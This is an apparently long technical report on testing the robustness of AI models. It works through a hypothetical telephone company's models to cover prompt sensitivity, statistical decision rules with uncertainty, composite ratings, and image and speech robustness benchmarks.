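The results of Hua and colleagues are largely compatible with those of Romanou and colleagues, although the two papers reach opposite conclusions. Hua and colleagues only reworded the instructions and changed the answer format, and most models in *Brittlebench* also coped well with paraphrases. The largest losses for three of these four models came from damage to words, which Hua and colleagues did not test. Romanou and colleagues note that another language model, GPT-4o, wrote their paraphrases, which may have been easier to read than the original questions. Rigid scoring could still explain some of the losses from extra symbols, because the models had to reply with an answer letter.

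When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning, its average loss under three kinds of word damage fell only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its results may be worse than in its other modes.

A single perturbation changed the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases. These changes may be minor, since any swap between two nearly equal models counts. Splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation left most of the order intact, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The telephone company should check whether the gap between its two best candidates is larger than the changes that perturbations cause.

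### Shares of variation

Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the prompt. They score each answer as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, then split the variance in two:

total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The brittleness score is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between versions of the same question. It was around half for most of the open models and above a quarter for the commercial ones.

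This share can rise when a model improves. Suppose the company writes each of 100 complaints in ten ways. The sorter is always right about 80 complaints, always wrong about 10, and right about half the versions of the other 10. Its accuracy is 85 per cent, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The variance within complaints is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 20 per cent of the total. If the company then fixes the sorter's errors on the 10 complaints it always got wrong, accuracy rises to 95 per cent and the total variance falls to 0.0475. The variance within complaints is still 0.025, so the brittleness score rises to 53 per cent, although no complaint has become more sensitive to wording. The company should therefore report the variance within complaints directly, or the share of complaints whose result depends on the wording.

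### Repeated runs

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose the sorter sends a complaint to billing with a probability of 0.9 and to technical support otherwise. Two runs on the same text will disagree with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. A tester who runs the clean and misspelt versions once each could therefore see an 18 per cent failure rate even if the misspelling had no effect.

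The tester needs to run both versions several times. If misspelling lowers the probability of "billing" to 0.8, a clean run and a misspelt run will disagree 26 per cent of the time. Two clean runs disagree 18 per cent of the time, so the misspelling adds 8 percentage points. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they describe their measure of prompt sensitivity as an upper limit when the model's answers are random.

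Setting the randomness to zero makes the comparison simpler, but the company should then use the same setting in practice. Running 100 complaints ten times each gives a better estimate for those 100, but the company would need to test more complaints to learn much about how the model handles others.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also distinguishes repeatability, tested by running the same prompt again, from robustness, tested by changing the wording, the order of the answers or the solved examples. It recommends that researchers publish the exact prompt, the randomness settings, the order of the questions, the number of prompt versions and the method for combining scores.

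### Scoring open-ended answers

The complaint sorter chooses from a fixed list, so it is easy to score. If the company also uses a language model to summarise complaints, many different summaries can be correct. Comparing the wording of each summary with one written by the tester would penalise "charged twice" where the tester had written "double billing". Perturbations would then look more harmful than they are, because changing the prompt often leads the model to express the same content in different words.

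A carefully written scoring program can be enough when answers have a definite form. For mathematics questions, Hua and colleagues used software that recognised equivalent expressions, and the rankings were as stable as with a judge model (a correlation of 0.96 in both cases). Ordinary prose usually needs a person or a judge model to score it. ISO/IEC 23282 may eventually offer guidance on evaluating such language tasks.

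The judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* agreed closely with the majority of human checkers, and a second judge model gave nearly the same results. But the first judge was always given the correct answer, and judging whether a summary leaves out something important is harder. The company should have people score a sample of answers, including answers to perturbed complaints, because a judge that works well on clean text may be misled by typing errors. The judge should not see which version of the complaint an answer came from.

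If the company's software expects a department name in a particular field, an answer in the wrong form doesn't reach anyone. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) therefore measures accuracy separately from whether software can read the answer. In its experiments with 140,000 answers, four models differed sharply in how sensitive they were to the requested format. Suppose a model picks the right department for 920 of 1,000 complaints, but the software can't read 60 of those answers. The model is 92 per cent accurate, but the system delivers only 86 per cent of complaints correctly. The company can fix the unreadable answers by restricting the model to valid outputs, without changing how it classifies complaints.

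Comparisons between question types need similar care. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) presents the same questions as multiple choice, true or false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended. Guessing succeeds half the time on true-or-false questions and almost never on open-ended ones, so a lower score on the open-ended version doesn't by itself show a lack of robustness.

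### Tables and series written as text

A company can also give a language model a table row or a time series by writing it out in words and numbers. A customer's row might become "months with the company: 10; monthly bill: €40; total charges: €400". The input is now text, but its fields still have fixed meanings, so the feature constraints still apply. If a program that simulates typing errors changes €40 to €04, the monthly bills no longer add up to the total.

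Testers should therefore separate changes in form from changes in data. For a change in form, they can convert the text back into a row and check that it matches the original. For a change in data, they should alter the row first, check it against the constraints, and then write it out as text. If they mix the two, they may not know whether a wrong prediction came from the layout or from customer data that violates the constraints.

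Writing out the data creates several new perturbations:

| Change in form | Does it preserve the data? |
|---|---|
| List the columns in another order | Yes |
| Rename "calls to the help desk" as "support contacts" | Yes, if the names mean the same |
| Rename it as "column 5" | No, because the model loses the meaning of the number |
| Write 1.200 instead of 1,200 | Only if the reader knows the German convention |
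| Replace a blank with "unknown" | Yes, unless "unknown" has its own meaning in the table |
| Round hourly traffic to the nearest 100 gigabytes | No, some detail disappears |
| List the newest reading first | Yes, if every reading has its time |

Shuffling the hours of the traffic log still destroys the series if the text leaves out the times. If the text gives the time of every reading, shuffling loses no information, but the test then measures the model's ability to sort a list as well as its ability to forecast.

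*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instructions in plain text, markdown, JSON and YAML. No format was best for every task, and GPT-4, the more capable model, was less sensitive to the format but still affected by it. The comparison tested formats for instructions, so it is only indirect evidence about how to format customer rows or traffic readings. The telephone company should try several layouts on its own data, choose one using validation data and keep it fixed during the final test. For a 24-hour forecast, it should also count how often the model returns something other than 24 numbers.

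## Turning test results into a verdict

Under the draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, the tester sets a limit on the performance drop before the test. If the measured drop is below the limit, the model counts as robust to the tested change. The draft applies the same rule to the failure rate and to the estimated probability that a random perturbation makes the model violate a requirement.

The draft leaves the limits to each organisation. Tamponi and colleagues note that the tolerance should be lower where the risks are higher, as in clinical decisions. The telephone company can base its limit on the accuracy its cancellation model needs for the discount campaign to avoid a loss. Suppose the campaign loses money once accuracy falls below 83 per cent. The model scores 90 per cent under normal conditions, so the limit is a drop of 7 points. The company has to set this limit before the test, because afterwards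 it could pick one that the model had already met.

Some measures in the draft don't give a pass or fail result. One estimates the smallest perturbation that would change a model's decision, and another measures the curvature of the model's outputs. ISO recommends using either one only to compare models.

### A drop of five points

The company tests the cancellation model on 2,000 ordinary rows and on 500 customers of the rival it has bought. Accuracy is 90 per cent on the ordinary rows and 85 per cent on the rival's customers. The drop is 5 points, so the model passes.

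A different sample of 500 customers would have given a slightly different score. If all the rows are independent, the standard error of the drop is

√(0.9 × 0.1/2,000 + 0.85 × 0.15/500) = 0.017

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about 3.4 points, so the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 8.4 points. The estimated drop of 5 points is within the limit of 7, but the interval extends above it.

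Laboratories that test physical products have long had rules for this. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the body that accredits British laboratories, says that a decision rule must explain the role of uncertainty. If nobody considers uncertainty at any stage, the risk of a wrong verdict is unknown, and UKAS calls the decision "worthless". When a measured value is exactly at the limit, the risk of a wrong verdict is 50 per cent. Many published standards have no decision rule, so an accredited laboratory has to agree one with its customer. A laboratory using the ISO draft would probably have to do the same.

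A guide to conformity assessment published by OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology, gives a formula for the probability that the true value is within an upper limit:

probability = Φ((limit − measured value) / standard error)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The formula assumes that errors are roughly normal and that little was known before the test. For the cancellation model, (7 − 5)/1.73 is about 1.15, which gives a probability of 88 per cent. The company might accept that for a discount campaign, but a hospital would probably want more certainty.

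To reduce the risk, the company can subtract a safety margin, called a guard band, from the limit. With a guard band of 3.4 points, the measured drop has to be 3.6 or less, and a model whose true drop is over 7 has at most a 2.5 per cent chance of passing. The ISO draft allows this, because the company can choose 3.6 as its limit. But the company has to estimate the margin of error in advance, so it has to plan how many rows to test.

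Most of the uncertainty comes from the 500 rival customers. Even with unlimited ordinary rows, the margin would still be 3.1 points. With about 2,200 rival customers and the same scores, the margin would shrink to 2 points, and the interval would fit under the limit.

Extra data doesn't remove the need for a guard band. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) examines a similar pass rule in manufacturing and proves that, in large samples, a process exactly at the limit passes about half the time. A guard band that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size, holds this risk at a chosen level.

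The margin of error is often smaller when the tester compares scores on clean rows and damaged copies of the same rows, because the difficulty of each row affects both scores. Suppose blank cells reduce accuracy on 1,000 customers from 90 to 86 per cent, with 50 predictions going from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The margin is 2.8 points if the clean and damaged rows are treated as separate samples, but 1.5 points if it is calculated from the change in each row. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same kind of paired calculation for two models that answer the same questions.

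Some guidance for AI tests already calls for reporting uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, includes a confidence interval or similar measure in its minimum requirements. ExecutiveGov reports that a NIST draft on benchmarks also recommends confidence intervals or standard errors. The ISO draft could add such a requirement and still let people choose their own limits.

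### Sixty failures in a thousand pairs

The complaint sorter gives a different department in 60 of 1,000 minimal pairs, and the company's limit is 8 per cent. For a failure rate p in n pairs, the Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. *CogniLoad* (2025), a test of reasoning in language models, uses this formula for its error bars, at 90 per cent confidence. The sorter's interval runs from 4.7 to 7.6 per cent, so it meets the limit even at the upper end. The Wilson interval also works when failures are rare. If the tester had tried 50 pairs and seen no failures, the ordinary formula would give a margin of zero, while the Wilson interval would reach 7.1 per cent.

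The pass depends on the pairs being independent. If many share templates, so that the whole set is only as informative as 500 independent pairs, the upper end rises to 8.4 per cent.

Göb, Uhlig and Colson (2024), in *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012*, apply the guide's reasoning to batches of goods, where an inspector counts the defective items in a sample. They distinguish the consumer's risk of accepting a bad batch from the producer's risk of rejecting a good one. For the complaint sorter, the ISO rule allows up to 79 failures in 1,000 pairs. A guarded rule that requires the whole interval to stay below 8 per cent allows only 63. The two rules give very different chances of passing:

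| True failure rate | ISO rule | Guarded rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7% (acceptable) | 88% | 21% |
| 9% (too high) | 12% | 0.1% |

The guarded rule almost never passes the bad model, but it also rejects the good one about four times in five. UKAS offers a third verdict, "retest", for results near the limit. The company can then test more pairs, but it should add the new results to the old ones and fix the number of rounds in advance. If it instead repeated the ISO test on new pairs alone, a model with a true failure rate of 9 per cent would have nearly a 50 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts.

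The chances in the table help the company plan a test, because they start from an assumed true rate. After the test, the company needs the probability that the true rate is too high, given the number of failures it counted. Göb and colleagues calculate this by combining the count with earlier evidence, such as results the company might have from previous versions of the sorter.

### What the interval leaves out

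The company needs the wider interval because it wants to know about customers it hasn't tested. If the cancellation model always gives the same answer to the same row, its drop on the 2,500 tested customers is exactly 5 points, with no sampling error, and the ISO rule could be defended on that basis. NIST's *New Report* (2026) calls this kind of result benchmark accuracy and distinguishes it from generalized accuracy, which concerns the broader population of similar cases. Two language models can differ clearly on a fixed set of questions without differing clearly in the broader population.

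That interval accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test cases. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that its intervals omit variation between training runs and systematic grading errors. For the complaint sorter, invalid minimal pairs are one source of systematic grading error, and adding more of them narrows the interval around the wrong failure rate.

Variation between training runs can decide the verdict. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, tested models that locate a smartphone in a mine from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. They trained each configuration repeatedly and passed it only if the 5th percentile of its results exceeded a set multiple of the score expected from guessing. One configuration's results fell into two groups, good and bad. Its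 average would have passed easily, but its 5th percentile was less than a tenth of the guessing level, so the configuration failed.

If the telephone company retrains its forecaster every month, it will use one training run at a time and may get a bad one. Estimating how bad takes many runs. Without assumptions about the distribution of the results, a 95 per cent lower bound on the 5th percentile requires at least 59. Platte and colleagues had 299 runs for their main result, but few companies could afford that many for a large model.

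### The traffic forecaster

A forecast in gigabytes is almost never exactly right, so the company measures the forecaster's drop in performance as a rise in average error. Suppose three-hour gaps in the log raise the error by 12 gigabytes, from 30 to 42, over a 12-week test, and the limit is a rise of 18. The rise varies from hour to hour with a standard deviation of 40 gigabytes. If the 2,016 hours were independent, the margin of error would be 1.7 gigabytes and the forecaster would pass comfortably.

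But bad hours come in runs. With a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next, as in the earlier examples, the margin is about 7.6 gigabytes, so the interval reaches 19.6 gigabytes, above the limit.

The company can estimate the margin without assuming a particular pattern of correlation by resampling whole blocks of time:

1. Divide the test period into its 12 weeks.
2. Draw 12 weeks at random, allowing repeats, and leave the hours within each week in order.
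3. Calculate the rise in error from the clean and damaged forecasts for the chosen weeks.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the interval.

Drawing single hours would break up the runs and bring back the misleading margin of 1.7. A week is a natural block because it preserves the daily and weekly patterns, but with only 12 blocks the interval will tend to be somewhat too narrow. Blocks of a day would give 84 draws but cut the links between neighbouring days. The company should try both and use the wider interval. *Beam Model Technical Report* applies the same principle to tests without a time order by drawing whole tasks in its bootstrap, which keeps repeated attempts at each task together.

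The mine study shows how little independent evidence a long recording can contain. Its windows of 700 readings start one reading apart, so neighbouring windows share 99.86 per cent of their data, and resampling individual windows would count near-copies as new evidence. Resampling whole walks through the mine would be better, but the final test, 34 months after training, included only two walks. The researchers instead varied which locations they included, which changed the precision of 0.39 by ±0.08, several times as much as repeating the training did.

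The company should also report the result by event. Suppose the test includes 24 separate gaps, and the error rises by more than 18 gigabytes after three of them. That is 12.5 per cent of events, with a Wilson interval from 4 to 31 per cent. The gaps may affect hundreds of hours, but the company has only 24 cases from which to judge how the forecaster handles the next gap. Reporting by event could also show a pattern that the average rise would hide, such as all three bad cases falling in the evening peak.

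### Small drops from weak models

A model that is poor to begin with has little to lose. Two suppliers offer the company cancellation models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary customers | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the rival's customers | 87% | 67% |
| Absolute drop | 8 points | 3 points |
| Relative drop in accuracy | 8.4% | 4.3% |
| Increase in errors | 160% | 10% |

If accuracy may drop by no more than 7 points, model A fails and model B passes, even though model A is correct for 20 more of every 100 rival customers. Using relative drops doesn't solve this problem, and it lets suppliers choose whether to report that model A lost 8.4 per cent of its accuracy or that it makes 2.6 times as many mistakes.

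The company actually needed an accuracy of at least 83 per cent, which model A meets and model B doesn't. It should therefore set a minimum score under changed conditions as well as a limit on the drop. The drop is still a useful warning, because a model that loses 8 points on this rival's customers might lose more on the next rival's.

### Averages, worst cases and curves

An average drop can hide a much larger drop in one group. Suppose 400 of the rival's 500 customers have prepaid contracts and 100 are businesses. The original cancellation model is right about 89 per cent of the prepaid customers and 69 per cent of the businesses, or 85 per cent overall. If it scored 90 per cent on both groups among the company's own customers, its accuracy fell by 1 point for prepaid customers and 21 points for businesses. The ISO draft guards against this by requiring testers to judge each part of the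 domain against its own limit.

The worst of many groups can also look bad by chance. If the company checks 20 groups that all perform acceptably, and each has a 2.5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 per cent. Before rejecting the model, the company should retest it on new customers from the suspicious group.

Averaging the test results is reasonable for accidental damage if the weights match how often each kind of damage occurs. The worst case matters more for attacks, as with the intrusion detector that Silva and colleagues tested.

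A single score also doesn't show how severe a perturbation must be before a model fails. The table shows the error of two hypothetical forecasters after gaps of different lengths in the log, divided by their error on a complete log.

| Length of gap | Forecaster X | Forecaster Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 hours | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 6 hours | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 12 hours | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 24 hours | 1.5 | 2.3 |
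| Average | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Both forecasters have the same average, but Y is better if the company repairs most faults within six hours, while X is safer if a fault can last all day. The company can turn the curve into a verdict by setting an error limit for a range of gap lengths, such as "error must not rise by more than 25 per cent after gaps of up to six hours". Only Y meets that requirement.

### No common unit

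In the company's tests, the cancellation model lost 5 points of accuracy, the sorter changed its choice of department in 6 per cent of pairs, and the forecaster's error rose by 40 per cent. The company can't use these results to rank the models by robustness, because the severity of the changes can't be measured in a common unit. Nobody can say how many typing errors in a complaint equal a three-hour gap in a traffic log, or how either compares with a new group of customers. A tester could make any of the three models look the most fragile by choosing a more severe change for it.

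Converting every change into a numerical distance doesn't help, because the distances used for images already fail for tables. Comparing scores with guessing doesn't help either, because the highest possible ratio depends on the number of possible answers. In the mine, guessing among 42 locations is right about 2.4 per cent of the time, and the precision of 0.39 is 16.5 times as high. A model that answers yes or no to equally common outcomes can score at most twice the guessing level.

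Testers could match the changes by frequency, for example by giving each model the worst damage the company expects once a month. That would make the test conditions more comparable, but the results would still be in percentages of customers, departments and gigabytes. Converting the results to money would give them a common unit. If the lost accuracy costs the company €4,000 a month and the misdirected complaints cost €2,700, the company has a reason to work on the cancellation model first. But this compares the consequences of the failures, so if the number of complaints doubled, the order would reverse without any change in either model.

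### The case for a rating

Buyers and regulators can't study dozens of severity curves for every product, so a composite rating combines the results into one number or grade. A buyer can set a minimum grade in a tender, a regulator can check many companies against the same requirement, and suppliers have a reason to improve. India's TEC, for example, wants its planned robustness standard to cover ratings.

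*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, averages the scores for different tasks, calculates 95 per cent intervals by resampling, and identifies the group of models that can't be distinguished from the leader. A public body can then choose the cheapest model in that group. *MÖVE* also counts how many neighbours in the ranking have intervals that don't overlap, but this is a stricter test than necessary for showing that two models differ. Scores of 80 ± 2 and 83 ± 2 have overlapping intervals, but if they are independent, their difference is 3 ± 2.8, which is statistically significant. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) argues that every benchmark that ranks models should report how stable its ranking is.

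Critics of composite ratings can reply that the ranking may depend on the weights as much as on the models. Suppose the company gives two complaint sorters ten tests with typing errors and one with dialect:

| | Sorter P | Sorter Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on each typing-error test | 96% | 86% |
| Accuracy on the dialect test | 69% | 82% |
| Average of all 11 tests | 93.5% | 85.6% |
| Average of the two categories | 82.5% | 84.0% |

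If every test has equal weight, sorter P scores higher than sorter Q, but the order reverses if every category has equal weight. *Beam Model Technical Report* averages within categories and then across them, so that a category with many tests doesn't dominate. But weighting categories equally is also a choice. If only 5 per cent of complaints are in dialect, sorter P will sort more complaints correctly overall but serve dialect speakers much worse than sorter Q.

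A composite score also lets a strong result in one category offset a failure in another, and it gives developers a target. The Beam team used its overall score to compare versions of the model and guide improvements. That is sensible during development, but a supplier working towards a public rating has little reason to fix faults that the rating leaves out.

A rating is still useful when it covers one task and one type of data, and every product is tested with the same faults at the same severities. The rating body should publish the weights, the interval and the separate results, and set a minimum for each category so that a good average can't hide a serious weakness. A single scale for cancellation models, traffic forecasters and complaint sorters would give buyers a meaningless number. The table lists what a tester should look for in each kind of data before accepting any verdict.

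| Data | Main failures | Valid perturbations | Split | Metric | Sign of a bad test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Missing values, wrong units, new categories, changed populations, manipulated fields | Changes that obey the feature constraints; real rows from the new population for shift | Random for independent rows from a stable population; otherwise by customer or time, to match use | Drop in accuracy or AUC, with a minimum score; robust accuracy for attacks | Altered rows contain totals that don't match the bills |
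| Time series | Gaps, stuck or drifting sensors, clock errors, new seasons and regimes | Faults with a realistic length and shape; real later data for regime changes | Earlier data for training and later data for testing, with a gap at least as long as the forecast | Rise in forecast error, overall and by event, with intervals from blocks of time | The tester shuffles the hours or counts each one as independent |
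| Text | Typing errors, rewording, dialect, quoted emails, deliberate changes | Changes that people have checked for label preservation | Texts from one author, template or incident on the same side; recent private texts for pretrained models | Failure rate on minimal pairs, alongside ordinary accuracy | The tester counts a correct response to a changed meaning as a failure |

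## Why image and speech models are often left for later

The telephone company may also use models that take images or sound, such as one that looks for rust in photographs of masts or one that transcribes calls to the help desk. A standard that starts with tables leaves both kinds of model for a later edition, as the fairness standard from India's TEC did.

### What standards bodies have said

The reasons on record concern fairness. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, by two TEC staff members and a defence researcher, notes that images and text often lack the structured labels of traditional datasets, which makes bias harder to detect. A fairness assessor may need photographs of people labelled by gender, but a robustness tester usually doesn't. For example, the company needs only photographs of masts with known rust to test whether blur makes the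 mast inspector miss it. The lack of structured labels is therefore a much weaker reason to start with tables when testing robustness.

ISO's statistical draft covers all kinds of data and gives no reason to postpone any of them. The sample perturbations in the annex to ISO/IEC's (2021) overview are all for images and sound. Any explanation of why a robustness standard would leave image and speech models for later is therefore an inference, and at least six are plausible.

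### Six possible reasons

A telecom standards body may start with the kinds of data its sector uses most. According to ETV Bharat's *TRAI Proposes Draft AI Guidelines For India's Telecom Sector* (2026), the Indian regulator lists network management, fraud detection, customer service and predictive maintenance as uses of AI. Industry panellists quoted in RCR Wireless' *Four roles AI can play in the telecom network* (2025) also emphasised keeping the network running, security and network management. Most of this work relies on logs and records, although customers also phone the help desk and maintenance crews take photographs. This justifies leaving image and speech models for later in telecom networks, but a committee on self-driving cars would start with camera images.

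Equipment is a more serious difficulty. A photograph depends on the lens, the light and the compression software, and a recording depends on the microphone and the room. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Ramos and colleagues, who found that a model's internal representation of a picture also records how the picture was taken and processed. These traces can outweigh the picture's content in the model's prediction, so a tester has to specify the equipment as well as the subject. Data from traffic meters also depends on the equipment, but nobody treats that as a reason to postpone time series. ISO suggests breaking the conditions of use into parts, such as weather, lighting and road conditions for a self-driving car.

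Images also have many dimensions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, while the company's customer table has five columns. Nobody can test every possible photograph, but a random sample is enough to estimate the failure rate. If a model fails on 5 per cent of 1,000 independent photographs, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, whether each photograph has a hundred pixels or a million. ISO presents high-dimensional data as a reason to use statistical methods.

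The number of dimensions matters more for attacks. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, cite a proof that, for some simple datasets, a model that makes any errors at all must have adversarial examples at a distance on the order of

1/√d

where d is the number of dimensions. This is about 0.45 for five columns and 0.0026 for the photograph. Real photographs are more complicated than those datasets, so the figures only illustrate how the distance shrinks. Size hasn't prevented attack tests on tables either, as the 24,222 columns of malicious-software data in *Tabular Bench* show.

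Realistic test data can be expensive. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) call collecting varied real images resource-intensive. The models they test assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian, so someone has to label whole scenes. Distorting existing images takes much less work because each altered image keeps its label. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) turned 4,368 photographs into more than 130,000 test images by applying six distortions at five strengths. The difficulty of getting labelled data therefore limits tests on real changes in conditions, but it limits them for tables too, since the company has to wait months to learn which of its rival's customers cancel.

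A general committee might also leave images to specialists. IEEE (2023) already has a standard for testing image recognition against both common damage and attacks, so duplicating it would waste effort. But that standard doesn't help a company with a speech recogniser. A general standard that relies on other committees should at least tell readers which documents to use.

The remaining reason is that a first edition needs a scope narrow enough for its committee to finish the work. This is a good argument for limiting the scope, but not for choosing tables over images, because IEEE approved its image project in November 2021 and published the standard less than 19 months later.

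### ImageNet-C and RobustBench

Postponing image models is harder to defend because methods for testing them already exist. Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C in 2019, four years before the main collections of shifted tables appeared. It applies 15 kinds of damage to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to test object recognition. The damage falls into four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital faults such as heavy compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, which gives 75 test conditions.

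Fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does, so the benchmark scales each result by the errors of AlexNet, an older neural network:

corruption error = sum of the model's error rates at the five levels ÷ sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same levels

The mean corruption error is a model's error relative to AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 kinds of damage and given as a percentage. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7. SqueezeNet made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs (41.8 against 43.5 per cent) but scored 104.4, so it was worse on damaged ones.

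A second version subtracts each model's clean error rate first, to measure how much the damage adds. The two versions can disagree, as in this hypothetical test with blur:

| | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's error rate | 45% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| New model's error rate | 25% | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% |

Measured against the old model, the new one has a corruption error of 280/350, or 80 per cent, and a relative corruption error of 155/125, or 124 per cent. The new model is better at every level, but blur increases its error more. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks: total errors fell considerably from AlexNet to ResNet, while the relative scores barely improved. A buyer who looked only at the relative score would make the same mistake as one who judged the two cancellation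 models only by their drops.

The companion test, ImageNet-P, uses short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by tilting. It measures how often the model's prediction changes between frames, so nobody has to label the pictures to calculate this failure rate.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common test for attacks, as ImageNet-C had for accidental damage. It publicly ranked more than 120 image models, all tested with AutoAttack, a combination of attacks in which some use the model's internal workings and others only its outputs. Because developers might tune their defences to AutoAttack, the team also invited outsiders to submit attacks designed for particular models.

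By default, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this makes the attack unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors spot nearly all of the altered pictures. However, such detectors only protect companies that run them. The paper also reports that AutoAttack became less effective as image resolution increased, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the ranking to detailed photographs.

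A lack of methods for testing image models is a poor reason to test tables first. Image tests had fixed severity levels and a common attack while researchers were still working out which altered table rows were valid. Validity was also easier to preserve in one respect, since a slightly darker photograph is still a possible photograph, whereas changing a customer's total charges can make the row invalid because the total must match the bills.

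### Newer image tests

ImageNet-C has become a less reliable test of robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the kinds of damage it tests, but many recent models learn from huge collections of web images, which already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Li and colleagues found examples of all four ImageNet-C damage groups in one such collection. A good score may therefore mean only that the model saw similar damage in training.

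LAION-C, their replacement, uses distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another changes the brightness in a chequerboard pattern. Among nine models trained on web images, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27 percentage points, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks. Li and colleagues also showed 19 people distorted pictures for 2.5 seconds each, and the best models matched or beat the best people. LAION-C is useful for testing how a model handles unfamiliar distortions, but a mast camera won't produce a mosaic, so the company still needs tests with ordinary image damage.

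Another criticism is that ImageNet-C makes models look too fragile. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who object that the benchmark treats the damage in each picture as new, even if the model has already processed many pictures with the same damage. A scratched lens blurs every photograph in the same way, and a model could adapt to it. This criticism is compatible with the previous one, because the score can overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar damage and still understate how well it would perform after adapting to its own camera.

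Recent models that answer questions about pictures still have large weaknesses. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 of them with 49 kinds of change, most at three strengths, making 133 settings in total. On MMBench, a set of questions that depend heavily on the picture, strong darkening lowered the accuracy of nine models by an average of only 1.6 points. Mild "glass blur", which looks much less serious to a person, lowered it by 8.1 points. The worst change for each model lowered its accuracy by between 26 and 34 points, and the largest losses came from stretching the picture or resampling it, as software does when it resizes an image. The company could cause losses like these by updating its photo software.

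Some of the other losses may be misleading. Inverting the colours lowered the models' scores by 10.1 points, but Saxena and colleagues kept the original answers. If a question asks for the colour of a car, inversion changes the correct answer, and turning the picture upside down can change the answer to a question about which object is above another. As with text, a model that responds correctly to the changed input is then marked wrong.

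The smaller worst-case losses are also uncertain. On MMMU-Pro, a harder set of 532 questions, the worst of the 133 settings lowered the scores of two of the models by 5.6 points each. If each change altered the result on a fifth of the questions at random, without making the model worse on average, the largest apparent loss could still easily reach 4 or 5 points, but chance can't explain losses of 26 points or more.

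### Testing speech

Speech researchers have long paid more attention to everyday noise than to attacks, because noise is always present and they have not solved it. As evidence, Hendrycks and Dietterich cite sets of noisy test recordings dating back to 2000. Hirsch and Pearce prepared the oldest set for a working group of ETSI, the European telecom standards institute, by adding real-world noise to spoken digits. So a telecom standards body was working on the robustness of speech recognition long before the current AI standards.

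Testers usually score a transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

The severity of noise has a natural scale too, the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech ÷ power of the noise)

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 decibels they are equal. A tester can mix street noise into a call in steps of 5 decibels and plot the errors, much as the company did with gaps in its traffic log. Typing errors in a complaint have no comparable scale, so speech is easier to test than text in this respect.

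Speech Robust Bench, which Shah and colleagues introduced in 2024, covers accents and deliberate attacks as well as noise. The team also found noticeable differences in robustness between English and Spanish speakers and between men and women.

### From artificial damage to real use

It is harder to know whether artificial damage predicts failures in use. Agnihotri and colleagues studied this with models trained on street scenes, comparing the models' scores on artificially damaged scenes with their scores on real photographs taken in fog, rain or snow, or at night.

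| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds in ImageNet-C | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Results on artificial frost predicted results on real fog better than results on artificial fog did. The poor result for night is less surprising, because the brightness change in ImageNet-C makes pictures lighter.

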